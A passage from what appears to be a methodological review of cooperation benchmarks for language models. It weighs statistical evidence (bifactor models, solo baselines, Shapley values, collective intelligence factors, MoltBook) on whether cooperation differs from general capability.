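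Related language models cause a different problem. Strauss and Preacher, in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, simulated 7,500 cases in 250 clusters, comparable to students in schools. Differences between clusters followed one factor, and differences within clusters followed four correlated factors. A bifactor model that ignored the clusters overestimated the loadings on the general factor and underestimated those on the specific factors. In one of their settings, half the variance lies between clusters and the factors within clusters correlate at 0.35, so about three-quarters of the variance that the bifactor model treats as general comes from differences between clusters.

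Maths and science scores from 8,074 American students in 211 schools showed the same pattern. The bifactor model fitted almost perfectly, and its omega hierarchical was 0.93. An analysis that separated school and student differences found one factor for differences between schools, but separate maths and science factors for differences between students in the same school. The bifactor analysis had already corrected its standard errors for the clustering of students in schools, but that correction does not change the factors. Likewise, resampling whole families of language models would give more accurate confidence intervals without correcting the factors.

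Leaderboard entries are heavily clustered. Hardy and colleagues point out that many of them are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Proprietary models cluster by company, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that cooperation varied between companies. A cooperation factor fitted to such data might describe only how five or six companies differ.

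The cooperation factor can also collapse during estimation. With three cooperation benchmarks, its loadings depend on three gaps, one for each pair, between the observed correlation and the part that *g* explains. The squared loading of the first benchmark is

(gap for 1 and 2) × (gap for 1 and 3) / (gap for 2 and 3)

In the example, all three gaps are 0.16, so the squared loading is 0.16 and the loading is 0.4. If chance reduces the last gap to 0.02, the squared loading becomes 1.28, which is impossible because a benchmark's total variance is 1. If the last gap is negative, there is no solution. Such results are likely in small samples. With 30 independent language models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.62 to 0.90, so the estimate of a true gap of 0.16 could fall anywhere from −0.02 to 0.26.

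The software may then fail to find an answer, or attach the whole factor to one benchmark. Even with 276 people, McAuliffe and colleagues could not get a result when using their general factor to predict all three traits at once. *Improving the Statistical Performance of Oblique Bifactor Measurement and Predictive Models* (2024) recommends adding more indicators to reduce such failures. A collapsed factor may only mean that the sample was too small, so it is not evidence for the sceptic.

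### How many language models a cooperation factor needs

The number of language models needed depends mainly on how strong the cooperation factor is. The table gives the number of independent models researchers would need for an 80% chance of finding a significant partial correlation between two cooperation benchmarks. These numbers are for the case where each benchmark loads 0.8 on general capability and researchers know every model's capability exactly.

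| Loading on the cooperation factor | Share of each benchmark's variance | Partial correlation | Language models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.44 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.25 | 125 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.11 | 635 |

These figures are optimistic because a bifactor model has to estimate capability and all the loadings from the same data. Haznitrama and colleagues treat 100 language models as the minimum for any valid factor analysis. Simulations suggest that 500 cases are often enough for a bifactor model, although weak factors can need more.

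Studies need more language models when some of the models are related. If each family contributes five models, and half of the variance left after removing capability lies between families, the number needed roughly doubles (1 + 4 × 0.5² = 2). For loadings of 0.3, it rises from 125 independent models to 250 models from 50 families. Because researchers also have to estimate capability, a sensible target would be between 250 and 500 models, each tested on at least three cooperation benchmarks, and preferably five or six in case some prove unreliable.

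No cooperation study has tested nearly enough models to fit a bifactor model. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models, and HiddenBench tested 15. Public leaderboards list thousands, but most are variants of the same base models, and many of the small ones would probably struggle to follow the rules of a long multiplayer game.

Some methods can work with fewer cases. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses a modified bifactor model with a penalty that pulls the estimates towards a single general factor, making them more stable when data are scarce. In a cooperation study, the same penalty would favour the sceptical view that the benchmarks measure only general capability, because a small sample could rarely provide enough evidence of a separate cooperation factor to outweigh it.

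A better option might be to estimate the ordinary benchmarks' loadings from a large leaderboard and hold them fixed while fitting the cooperation factor to a smaller group of models. This would leave far fewer numbers to estimate from the small sample, and the required sample size would move closer to the 39 or 125 in the table. The approach works only if the loadings are the same in both groups, which is doubtful when the leaderboard consists of small open models and the cooperation study tests the latest commercial ones.

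## Comparing the same model alone and in a group

Subtracting a capability score or fitting a bifactor model takes a large sample of models, which cooperation studies rarely have. Another approach holds task skill fixed by design. Researchers give a model a task to do alone, give the same task to a group of copies of that model, and compare the group's score with the model's score alone, called the *solo baseline*. Because each model is compared with itself, researchers don't need a capability index or other models to show that a model does worse in a group.

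HiddenBench used this design to compare groups with a single agent that had all the facts. Yadav and colleagues also compared each model with itself when they automated one side of the exchanges.

### Solving a maze alone and in pairs

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 language models small mazes on a six-by-six grid, drawn with text symbols for walls, paths, start and goal. Each model worked under three conditions:

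1. One agent saw the whole maze and wrote out a route.
2. One agent saw two copies of the maze, each with about half the cells hidden. Together, the copies showed every cell.
3. Two copies of the model saw one incomplete map each. They had to exchange messages and agree on every move.

The researchers ran each condition 100 times per model and scored how far the agents got toward the goal. When shown the whole maze, about half the models solved it nearly every time. About a third of the models did significantly worse when given two incomplete maps instead. Nearly all the models did significantly worse in pairs than alone.

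Some pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same either way, so the mistake was not obvious.

The second condition, in which one model merges two incomplete maps by itself, matters because moving from the whole maze to a pair both splits the information and requires the agents to talk. If a model can't merge the maps alone, its failure in a pair is weak evidence of how it works with a partner. On mazes larger than six by six, most models' scores dropped sharply in the second condition. Anyone who compared only the first and third conditions on those mazes would have mistaken a problem with merging maps for a problem with collaboration.

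The pairs also had to move one step at a time, while a single agent could write the whole route and then revise it. The marking caused some of the loss too. Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore separately, which the instructions arguably allowed but the marking program could not interpret. To isolate the effect of a partner, researchers could add a fourth condition in which one agent sees both maps but has to move one step at a time.

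### Splitting the drop into two parts

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the maze design to 32 puzzles and tested 11 models from seven providers. The spatial puzzles mostly involve finding routes, the relational ones involve networks such as family trees, and the constraint ones involve tasks such as scheduling meetings or packing boxes. Each model attempted each puzzle 50 times per condition, for a score between 0 and 1. The table shows averages over all 11 models.

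| Condition | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the full problem | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent with both partial views | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two agents with one partial view each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Share of the total drop that came with the second agent | 85% | 86% | 80% |

Sun and colleagues report that one agent with both partial views recovers 93–99% of its full score, although the averages in the table are 93–97%. The 80–86% in the last row are also averages for the three kinds of puzzle, so an individual model's share could fall outside that range. But for every model, adding a partner lowered the score at least three times as much as splitting the information did.

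Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four habits. Agents stated things that neither could have known, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, didn't combine the two views before answering, and accepted an answer without checking it. Adding an instruction against each habit to the prompt recovered about 38% of the loss. The researchers take this as evidence that the failures come from behaviour rather than a limit on reasoning. The size of the loss therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

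### Why fixing task skill does not fix general capability

The drop shows only that the joint version is harder, though Davidson and colleagues interpret it as proof that collaboration is a "distinct axis of capability". Nearly everyone runs more slowly on sand than on a track, but running on sand would be a separate ability only if some good track runners were consistently poor on sand.

The solo baseline removes differences in maze-solving, but not differences in general capability that an easy maze doesn't test. Suppose every model scores 100% alone. Each model's loss is then 100 minus its group score, so if the group scores correlate with general capability at 0.8, the losses correlate with it at −0.8. In that case, the baseline shows that all the models can do the task, but it doesn't separate cooperation from general capability.

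In the maze study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve the small mazes alone, but o3 did far better when each was paired with a copy of itself. Davidson and colleagues point to the first messages, where o3 set out a coordinate system and GPT-4.1 mini did not. However, o3 was also one of two models that stood out for solving much larger mazes alone, up to 12 by 12. The small mazes may have been too easy to show how much stronger o3 is, and that strength could explain why it did better in a pair.

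Sun and colleagues reported that the weakest models lost about half of their solo score in a group, and that the loss shrank steadily as capability rose. If so, capability would largely predict a model's loss, as the sceptic expects. But they ordered the models by average loss and gave no separate measure of capability, so the finding is partly circular.

The pattern has some exceptions, such as in the maze study, where Grok 3 Mini did better in pairs than the larger Grok 3. But a few exceptions would turn up even if losses followed capability closely, as with the mismatched pairs of models in *Social Arena*.

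### Equal budgets and independent attempts

Agents in many group tasks all see the same problem, and a group often beats a single agent. The group may have gained from working together, or it may just have done more computing. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure called *collaboration gain*:

collaboration gain = group score / best score of a single agent with the same total budget

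The budget can be the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), attempts or tool uses. A collaboration gain of 1 means the group did no better than one agent with the same resources. Fan and colleagues argue for a standard and don't report measurements, so this example is invented. Four agents use 40,000 tokens between them and score 66%. One agent with 10,000 tokens scores 55%, so the group seems to have gained 20%. But one agent with 40,000 tokens scores 64%, so the collaboration gain is only 1.03.

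The single agent has to use its budget well, and the simplest way is to try the problem several times and choose the most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 65% of the time and the majority of five is right 68% of the time. A group of five agents that talks at length and scores 68% has therefore gained nothing from talking. In practice, one model's attempts tend to share errors, so voting usually helps less than this.

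*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which debates between agents did not reliably beat this kind of repeated sampling. The paper's own experiments include a group whose agents work without talking, but that group joins its agents' outputs together without taking a vote, so it is easier to beat than a majority vote.

Giving the single agent and the pair equal budgets would probably not shrink the losses in the puzzle study. Each pair could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds, while the single agent had one answer and one chance to revise it. More attempts could only help the single agent, which would make the loss larger.

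### Noise between identical runs

A fair comparison also has to allow for chance. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much scores differ between set-ups that ought to perform the same. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with two attempts at each task. One set-up had no coordination, and the other two kept a record of failed attempts. Of those two, one summarised the record at the start of the next attempt. The other let the agent act, then put a warning at the top of the result if the action matched one in the record.

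On the first attempt, the record was empty, so neither kind of coordination could have any effect and the success rates should have been about equal. But in the first run of the experiment, the three gaps between set-ups were 8, 10 and 18 percentage points, and the 18-point gap was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. In the second run, the gaps were −3, 0 and −3 points.

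The −3 to +18 range overstates the noise somewhat. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy consider only one of the three comparisons clean, because the set-up with the summary still ran some extra code when the record was empty. The clean comparison gave gaps of 10 and 0, with a combined estimate of +5 and a 95% interval from −2 to +12. In its first run, 32 of the 100 tasks still succeeded under one set-up and failed under the other. The simulated customer words its messages slightly differently each time, so the conversations diverge.

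A study would need to run about 250 tasks under both set-ups for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points, and about 1,000 for a gap of 5 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy list ten published gains from coordination, and seven are below 12 points, including a group's 1.8-point gain over a single agent on a coding test. They stress that these studies used other models and tests, where the noise could be larger or smaller. The gaps they measured themselves on 30 airline tasks were about zero.

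Noise of this size can't explain the average losses in the puzzle study. The smallest average loss, on constraint puzzles, was about 13 points, and each average covers thousands of attempts. The noise matters much more when comparing models. If one model loses 20 points in a pair and another loses 25, a study with 100 attempts per condition can't show which works better with a partner.

### Gains and the 45% threshold

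Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of group, with the same limit on total reasoning rounds. The table shows the single agent's average and the best group's average on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
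| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that groups help less once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call the returns above this level "diminishing" in one place and "negative" in another. Workbench is an exception to the stronger claim, because one kind of group still improved on a single agent that scored well above 45%. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the single agent's success rate. PlanCraft tasks consist of a few steps in a fixed order, and groups wasted effort dividing them up, whereas agents on Finance Agent could research different sources at the same time. The statistical model behind the 45% finding explained 37% of the variation in scores in data not used to fit it.

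Some of the shrinkage is arithmetic. Suppose a group always corrects a fifth of a single agent's errors. If the agent scores 35%, the group gains 13 points, or 37% of the agent's score, but if the agent scores 63%, the group gains only 7.4 points, or 12%. This effect can't explain why some groups did worse than a single agent, which Kim and colleagues attribute to coordination overhead.

Chance can produce the same pattern. An unlucky run lowers a single agent's score and raises the group's gain, so low solo scores go with large gains even when the group adds nothing. On two of the six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems per combination of model and group. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error of a score on 20 problems is about 11 percentage points.

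Models can also rank differently depending on whether the drop in score is measured in points or as a ratio. A model that scores 90% alone and 60% in a group loses 30 points, or a third of its score. A model that goes from 40% to 20% loses 20 points, or half of its score. The first model is worse at working in a group by points but better by ratio, and the data don't show which measure is right.

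### The reliability of a gap

Subtracting one score from another removes what they share and keeps the errors of both. Suppose that solo scores and group scores each have a variance of 1 across models and a reliability of 0.9, and that they correlate at 0.8. The variance of the difference is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

Each score has an error variance of 0.1. Independent errors add up even when the scores are subtracted, so the difference has an error variance of 0.2. Half of its variance is error, and its reliability is only 0.5. When the two scores have equal variances, the general formula is

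reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − r) / (1 − r)

where *r* is the correlation between them.

| Reliability of each score | Reliability of the difference if r = 0.5 | Reliability of the difference if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Ranking models by the gap between their solo and group scores is least reliable when group scores follow solo scores closely. That is also when the case that these benchmarks measure only general capability is strongest, and when a precise measurement would be most useful. Researchers can be sure that nearly every model does worse in a pair and still be unable to say which model's score drops the most. Averaging over more tasks and more attempts makes the ranking more reliable.

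The difference between group and solo scores also correlates with the solo score. In the example, the correlation is −0.32, so models that are better alone appear to gain less from working in a group. Researchers could remove this correlation by regressing group scores on solo scores and using the residuals. The residuals would still contain errors from both scores, and their reliability in this example would be 0.54, hardly better than that of the difference.

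### Whether gaps agree across tasks

If the gap reflects a stable property of a model, a model with a large gap on one joint task should also have large gaps on others. This is convergent validity again, applied to gaps instead of scores.

Sun and colleagues found the same order of losses in all 11 models, with the largest on spatial puzzles and the smallest on constraint puzzles. This shows that some kinds of puzzle are harder to solve jointly, but not that the models rank the same on each kind. Their ranking could change completely from one kind to another even if all 11 lost the most on spatial puzzles.

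They also predicted the losses on held-out puzzles, using the model's identity, the kind of puzzle and features of the conversations such as length. The predictions explained almost half of the variation (R² = 0.475). The weakest models had the largest positive coefficients, which suggests that they tend to lose more on most puzzles. But the conversation features came from those same held-out puzzles, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from a stable property of each model.

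A more direct test would calculate each model's average loss on half of the puzzles and correlate it with the loss on the other half. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.95, even if the models were independent. If the gaps had a reliability of 0.5, two tasks that measured the same property would show a correlation of only about 0.5. A study would need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, and with 11 it would succeed about one time in three.

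Comparing two joint tasks with the same solo runs would make the gaps between joint and solo scores look related even if they weren't, because an unlucky solo run would make the model appear to do relatively well on both tasks. With the numbers from the reliability example, the two gaps would have a correlation of 0.25 even if the true gaps were unrelated. Researchers can prevent this by running the solo condition separately for each comparison.

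The studies by Kim and Sun also point to different relationships between gaps and ability. In Kim's study, groups helped most where single agents did badly, while in Sun's, the weakest models lost the most by working in pairs. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. When every agent has access to the whole task, extra agents can make up for a weak one. When each agent has only half of the information, a pair can rarely beat a single agent that has all of it, and weak models are worse at exchanging what they know. A model's gap on one type of task may therefore be a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

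Even consistent gaps between solo and group scores could come from general capability, if weaker models lose more points on every joint task. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the gaps with capability scores from separate tests, across enough independent models to tell a weak relationship from a strong one.

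## What a member adds to a group, and whether groups have a factor of their own

Solo-baseline studies mostly pair a model with copies of itself, so they can't show whether a particular member helps the groups it joins. With mixed groups, researchers can look for members that consistently raise their groups' scores by more than their own skill explains. They can also test whether some groups do well on every kind of task, as generally capable models do. These properties are separate, because a group might do well on everything when its members happen to complement one another, even if none of them would improve a different group.

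### Dividing a group's score among its members

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a group's score among its members. Each member's share is how much the score rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose three agents answer questions together. A and B know the same things, and each scores 60% alone. C scores 30% alone but knows some things that A and B don't. A and B together still score 60%, but either of them paired with C scores 78%, and all three together also score 78%.

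| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 18 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 18 |
| C, A, B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 48 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28 | 28 | 22 |

For a group of *n* members, the Shapley value of member *i* is the sum, over every set *S* of the other members, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (score of S with i − score of S)

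The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. This is the only rule that divides the full group's score exactly among its members, gives interchangeable members equal credit, gives nothing to a member that never changes a score, and gives credits that add up across tasks when the scores are added up.

A member's Shapley value includes its own skill. Each member joins first in a third of the orders, where it adds its whole solo score, so 20 of A's 28 points come from working alone. The rest of a member's value need not come from cooperation either. C is useful mainly because its knowledge differs from A's and B's, and it could be just as useful without exchanging a message with either.

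### Solo strength and contribution among models

In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (October 2026) compared models' solo scores with what the models added to groups. They used five pools of three to eight models, ranging from small specialised models to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. They tested the groups on 12 ordinary benchmarks, using 12 collaboration methods of three kinds. Routing methods send each question, or part of it, to one model. In agentic methods, such as debate, the models read and revise one another's answers. Training methods adjust the models, or a component that combines their answers.

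Computing exact Shapley values for eight models takes up to 256 runs, one for each subset. Feng and colleagues instead used nine runs to measure each model's *leave-one-out* contribution, which is how far the full group's score falls when that model is removed.

Across five pools and three families of methods, 12 of the 15 correlations between solo strength and contribution were not statistically significant, and the other three were weak, at 0.29 or below. None of the nine correlations in the three pools of larger or more capable models was significant. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model's leaderboard position is a poor guide to its value to a group.

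The use of leave-one-out may explain part of this result. In the three-agent example, A and B know the same things, so removing either one leaves the group's score unchanged. Their leave-one-out contributions are therefore both 0, while C's is 18. As a result, solo strength has a correlation of −1 with leave-one-out contribution but +1 with the Shapley value. Leading models are likely to overlap in this way, since they can answer many of the same questions.

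Feng and colleagues checked leave-one-out against exact Shapley values in the pool of four small specialised models. The ordinary correlation was 0.66, but the rank correlation, which the main results use, was only 0.42. They did not repeat the check in the more capable pools, where the overlap may be greater.

Pooling the benchmarks could also hide a relationship. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on an easy benchmark, where they add 2 points and 1 point to a group. On a hard benchmark, they score 40% and 30% and add 6 points and 5 points. The stronger model adds more on both, but the rank correlation between score and points added is −0.6 across all four results, because groups have more room to improve on the hard benchmark.

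The significance test, as described, shuffles results within each model. This leaves each model's average solo strength and average contribution unchanged, so the test is poorly suited to checking whether stronger models contribute more overall. The commercial pool also contains only three models, however many benchmarks they are run on.

### Training a model to contribute

The same paper has better evidence that a model's contribution to a group can differ from its solo strength, because it compares versions of one model. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B on eight tasks in groups with three larger models, which stayed fixed. They rewarded one version for its own correct answers and another for the group's. The table gives the average gain over the untrained model, in percentage points, for a method called SLM-MUX, which runs several models in parallel and picks the final answer from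 their outputs.

| Reward during training | Gain working alone | Gain in the group |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer (GRPO, a standard training method) | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| The group's answer | 3.9 | 5.4 |

The two versions improved by about the same amount when working alone, so solo skill can't explain why one helped the group much more. The result is less clear with the other two collaboration methods, because training on the group's answer also produced the larger solo gains, which may account for some of the group's improvement.

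The extra gain may not reflect a general skill at working with others. On one chemistry question, under a method that merges several models' answers, the model contributed 34,350 characters before it was trained on the group's answer and 4,059 afterward. The shorter answer may just be easier for the merging model to use. The trained model also improved groups that used two collaboration methods not used in its training, which suggests that some of the gain was not specific to one method, but those tests covered only two tasks.

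### Assigning people to many teams at random

The Shapley value and leave-one-out both include a member's own skill in its contribution. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, designed an experiment that removes that skill. They tested 255 people individually on memorising words, pictures and stories; finding the highest point of an unknown function by guessing; and completing visual patterns. They then randomly assigned each person to three or four successive groups of three, which did similar tasks together.

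The calculation has three steps:

1. Predict each group's score on a task from its members' individual scores on that task.
2. Subtract the prediction from the group's actual score, and average the result over the three tasks.
3. For each person, average these differences over all the groups that the person joined.

The final figure is a person's "team player index". Repeated random assignment matters because one successful group can't show whether a particular member or the mix of members caused its success. If several groups with different members all do better than predicted after the same person joins, that person is the likely cause.

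Replacing an average member with someone one standard deviation higher on this index raised the group's performance by 0.129 standard deviations (*p* = 0.026), about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. Without subtracting individual skill, the increase was 0.244, so roughly half of what people contributed came from their individual skill at the tasks.

The index had almost no correlation with IQ (0.045) and a small but significant correlation (0.156) with a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The approximate 95% intervals, −0.08 to 0.17 and 0.03 to 0.27, overlap, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the index is more strongly correlated with social skill than with IQ. Groups with a higher average index did better on a code-breaking task that Weidmann and Deming had not used to calculate it, but the result was not significant (*p* = 0.185).

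With so few groups per person, the index is too noisy to rank individuals. If everything else affecting a group's adjusted score has a standard deviation of 0.5, an index based on four groups would have a reliability of only 0.21, compared with 0.87 for one based on 100 groups. Language models can join 100 groups more easily than people can, and they can start each one with no memory of earlier partners.

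Nobody seems to have used this design to test models as group members. The closest work, *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), tested 249 people as leaders. Each led six teams of three people and six teams of three AI agents. The teams solved puzzles whose clues were spread among the members, as in HiddenBench. Leaders' results with the two kinds of team correlated at 0.81 after correction for measurement error, and at 0.69 with further controls for skills such as solving the puzzles alone and typing quickly.

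This shows that AI agents can serve as teammates in such an experiment, but not which models make good teammates, since the agents were used to test people. Researchers could reverse the experiment by rotating many different models through randomly formed groups, then correlating each model's index with a broad capability score, as Weidmann and Deming did with IQ. More groups would make each model's index more precise, but with only a few dozen models, the confidence interval for that correlation would still be wide. The index would also depend on the pool of partners, since a model might help weak partners but add nothing to strong ones.

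### A general factor for groups of people

A *collective intelligence factor* is a property of whole groups. Researchers give many groups the same set of tasks and extract a factor from the scores, as they do for individual models. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, did this in two studies with 699 people working in groups of two to five. A single factor accounted for over 40% of the variance in group performance.

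A dominant factor alone would not show that groups have an ability of their own, because groups of clever people would probably do well on most tasks. Woolley and colleagues therefore tested how closely the factor tracked members' individual intelligence. It correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member, but at 0.26 with the members' average social sensitivity. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking also tended to score lower.

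*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The groups' scores on different tasks correlated at 0.28 on average, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variance. How the members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual intelligence did.

The 43% is less impressive than it looks, because the average correlation between tasks is only 0.28. With five tasks, that is enough for the first component to explain 42% of the variance, and even uncorrelated tasks would give 20%. So the groups' scores on different tasks are correlated, but much less than language models' scores on ordinary benchmarks are.

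Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed the earlier evidence and concluded that it did not support a single factor. The World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) reports Crede's view that several things, including leadership, communication and decision-making, affect how well a team does, and that no single factor can represent them all. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. The later pooled analysis covers far more groups than the original studies, but it is not an independent check because Woolley and Malone are among its authors.

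The factor may also depend on how groups meet. Barlow's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* summarises a study of people working together online. The groups' performance depended more on the task and on how members communicated than on members' intelligence, and a general factor did not necessarily appear. Language-model agents also work together through text, so the online result may be more relevant to them.

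### The factor in groups of language models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, looked for the same factor in 108 groups of three, five or eight agents. They used eight models, including GPT-4o mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Some groups were made up of copies of one model and others were mixed. In some groups every agent saw everyone else's answers, in others a single hub was connected to all the rest, and in others the connections were random. Each agent answered alone, then read the answers of the agents it was connected to and revised its own. The group's answer was the most common one or, for code and writing, the one most similar to the others.

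The five tasks were general knowledge, competition maths, legal chess moves, short programs, and writing sentences that include a list of given concepts. Scores on these tasks correlated at 0.55 on average, and one factor accounted for 66.3% of the variance, while the next accounted for 18.7%. A factor built from any four tasks also predicted groups' scores on the fifth, with correlations above 0.8 for three tasks and around 0.5 for the other two.

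Zhou and colleagues put the factor on a scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The scores below are for groups of three identical agents after two rounds.

| Model in the group | Group factor score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 116.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 112.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 107.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.2 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 73.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.6 |
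| GLM-4 9B | 52.9 |

This is nearly the order of the models' scores when they work alone, as one would expect if each group's performance depended only on its members' ability. In a simple majority vote, copies of the model that is better at a task also form the better group at it, so any general factor among the models reappears among their groups even if the models have no skill at collaboration.

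Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the collaboration process matters more than individual intelligence. They predicted each group's factor score from several features of the group and estimated the importance of each feature. "Skill congruence" accounted for more than 50% of the total importance, and the members' average intelligence accounted for 37%. But skill congruence is the correlation between the agents' individual scores and their numbers of connections, so it measures whether the researchers put the strongest models in the best-connected positions. It is also calculated from the same individual scores as the average, and it is undefined for the 38 groups where every agent had the same number of connections.

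A model's position in a group does affect the group's score. One set of five models scored 97.5 when all the agents were connected and 108.4 when the strongest, Qwen2.5 32B, was the hub. Another group contained the stronger Qwen2.5 72B but scored only 98.8. These differences show that a group does better when its most capable member has the most influence, but not that some models are better than others at listening, explaining or sharing information.

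The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 108 groups are 54 arrangements, each run with two rounds and with three, and the two versions usually scored within a few points of each other. All the groups draw on the same eight AI models. The single-factor statistical model fitted well by one common measure, but eight AI models provide little evidence about how capability and collaboration vary separately.

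The factor in these groups is best explained as the general capability factor of individual models, appearing at group level and modified by which agents receive each other's messages. The case for a separate factor is stronger in human groups, where the group factor was only weakly related to members' intelligence, although critics dispute whether a single factor exists. The five tasks Zhou and colleagues chose also make a separate factor hard to find, because every agent sees the whole question and could answer it alone.

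A fairer test would use several tasks in which each agent holds different information. Researchers would predict each group's score from its members' solo scores on the same material and from how the members are connected, then check whether the differences between actual and predicted scores correlated across tasks. If they did in groups built from many unrelated models, group performance would depend on something that the members' ordinary capability does not explain.

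## The lack of real-world outcomes to predict

The sceptic's fourth premise is that the part of a cooperation score left after subtracting general capability adds nothing to what capability already predicts. Testing this requires a criterion, an outcome outside the test, for many models, but hardly anybody records a suitable one for cooperation between AI systems. Psychologists who select job applicants call the difficulty of measuring such outcomes the criterion problem. It is much easier for them to score an interview than to record fairly how well someone does the job.

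Validity studies of AI benchmarks usually compare scores with other tests rather than real-world outcomes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* checked common-sense scores against eight "downstream" tasks, but these were also short multiple-choice tests, some with fewer than 70 questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* points out that the comparison benchmark may itself be invalid. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a score has predictive validity only if it predicts performance in deployment. Few benchmarks come close. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

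### What a usable criterion needs

To be relevant, a criterion for cooperation must depend on how a system deals with others, and somebody must care about it. The revenue of a shop run by several agents matters to its owner, but it may depend mostly on what the shop sells.

The outcome also has to be measured reliably, because random variation in the outcome can obscure a real correlation just as random variation in the test can. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.9 and the outcome's is only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.26, which would not be statistically significant with 30 models.

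The outcome must be measured independently of the test. If the same language model grades both, its biases will make the scores correlate. Models also have to differ on the outcome, and researchers need results for enough models to see a pattern.

### Agents left to themselves on MoltBook

MoltBook is a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to write anything. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li et al., 2026) investigated whether the forum's agents, by then over two million, solve problems together when nobody organises them. The researchers added accounts that looked like ordinary members and used them to post tasks with known answers.

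| Task | Posts | Posts without outside comments | Result where agents did comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer on 4 of 35 posts |
| School maths, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Counting on from a number | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that most often power OpenClaw agents, correctly answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions when working alone. The forum produced a correct answer to 0.19% of them. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not create collective intelligence, and that the main obstacle is that agents hardly interact. The maths results support this, although the agents chose which posts to answer and may have picked the ones they could solve. On the 35 exam questions that drew comments, the forum got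 4 right and the two models got 5 and 7, a difference too small to show that discussion made the answers worse.

The 98.4% applies to the researchers' own exam questions, not to MoltBook as a whole. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted 6.7 million comments on 1.3 million posts over 40 days, about five per post. But only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

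The forum has little relevance as a criterion for cooperation. Nobody had told the agents to answer strangers' exam questions, and an agent that ignores one has not let down a partner. Li and colleagues also measured the response of the forum as a whole, so the results cannot show which models make better forum members.

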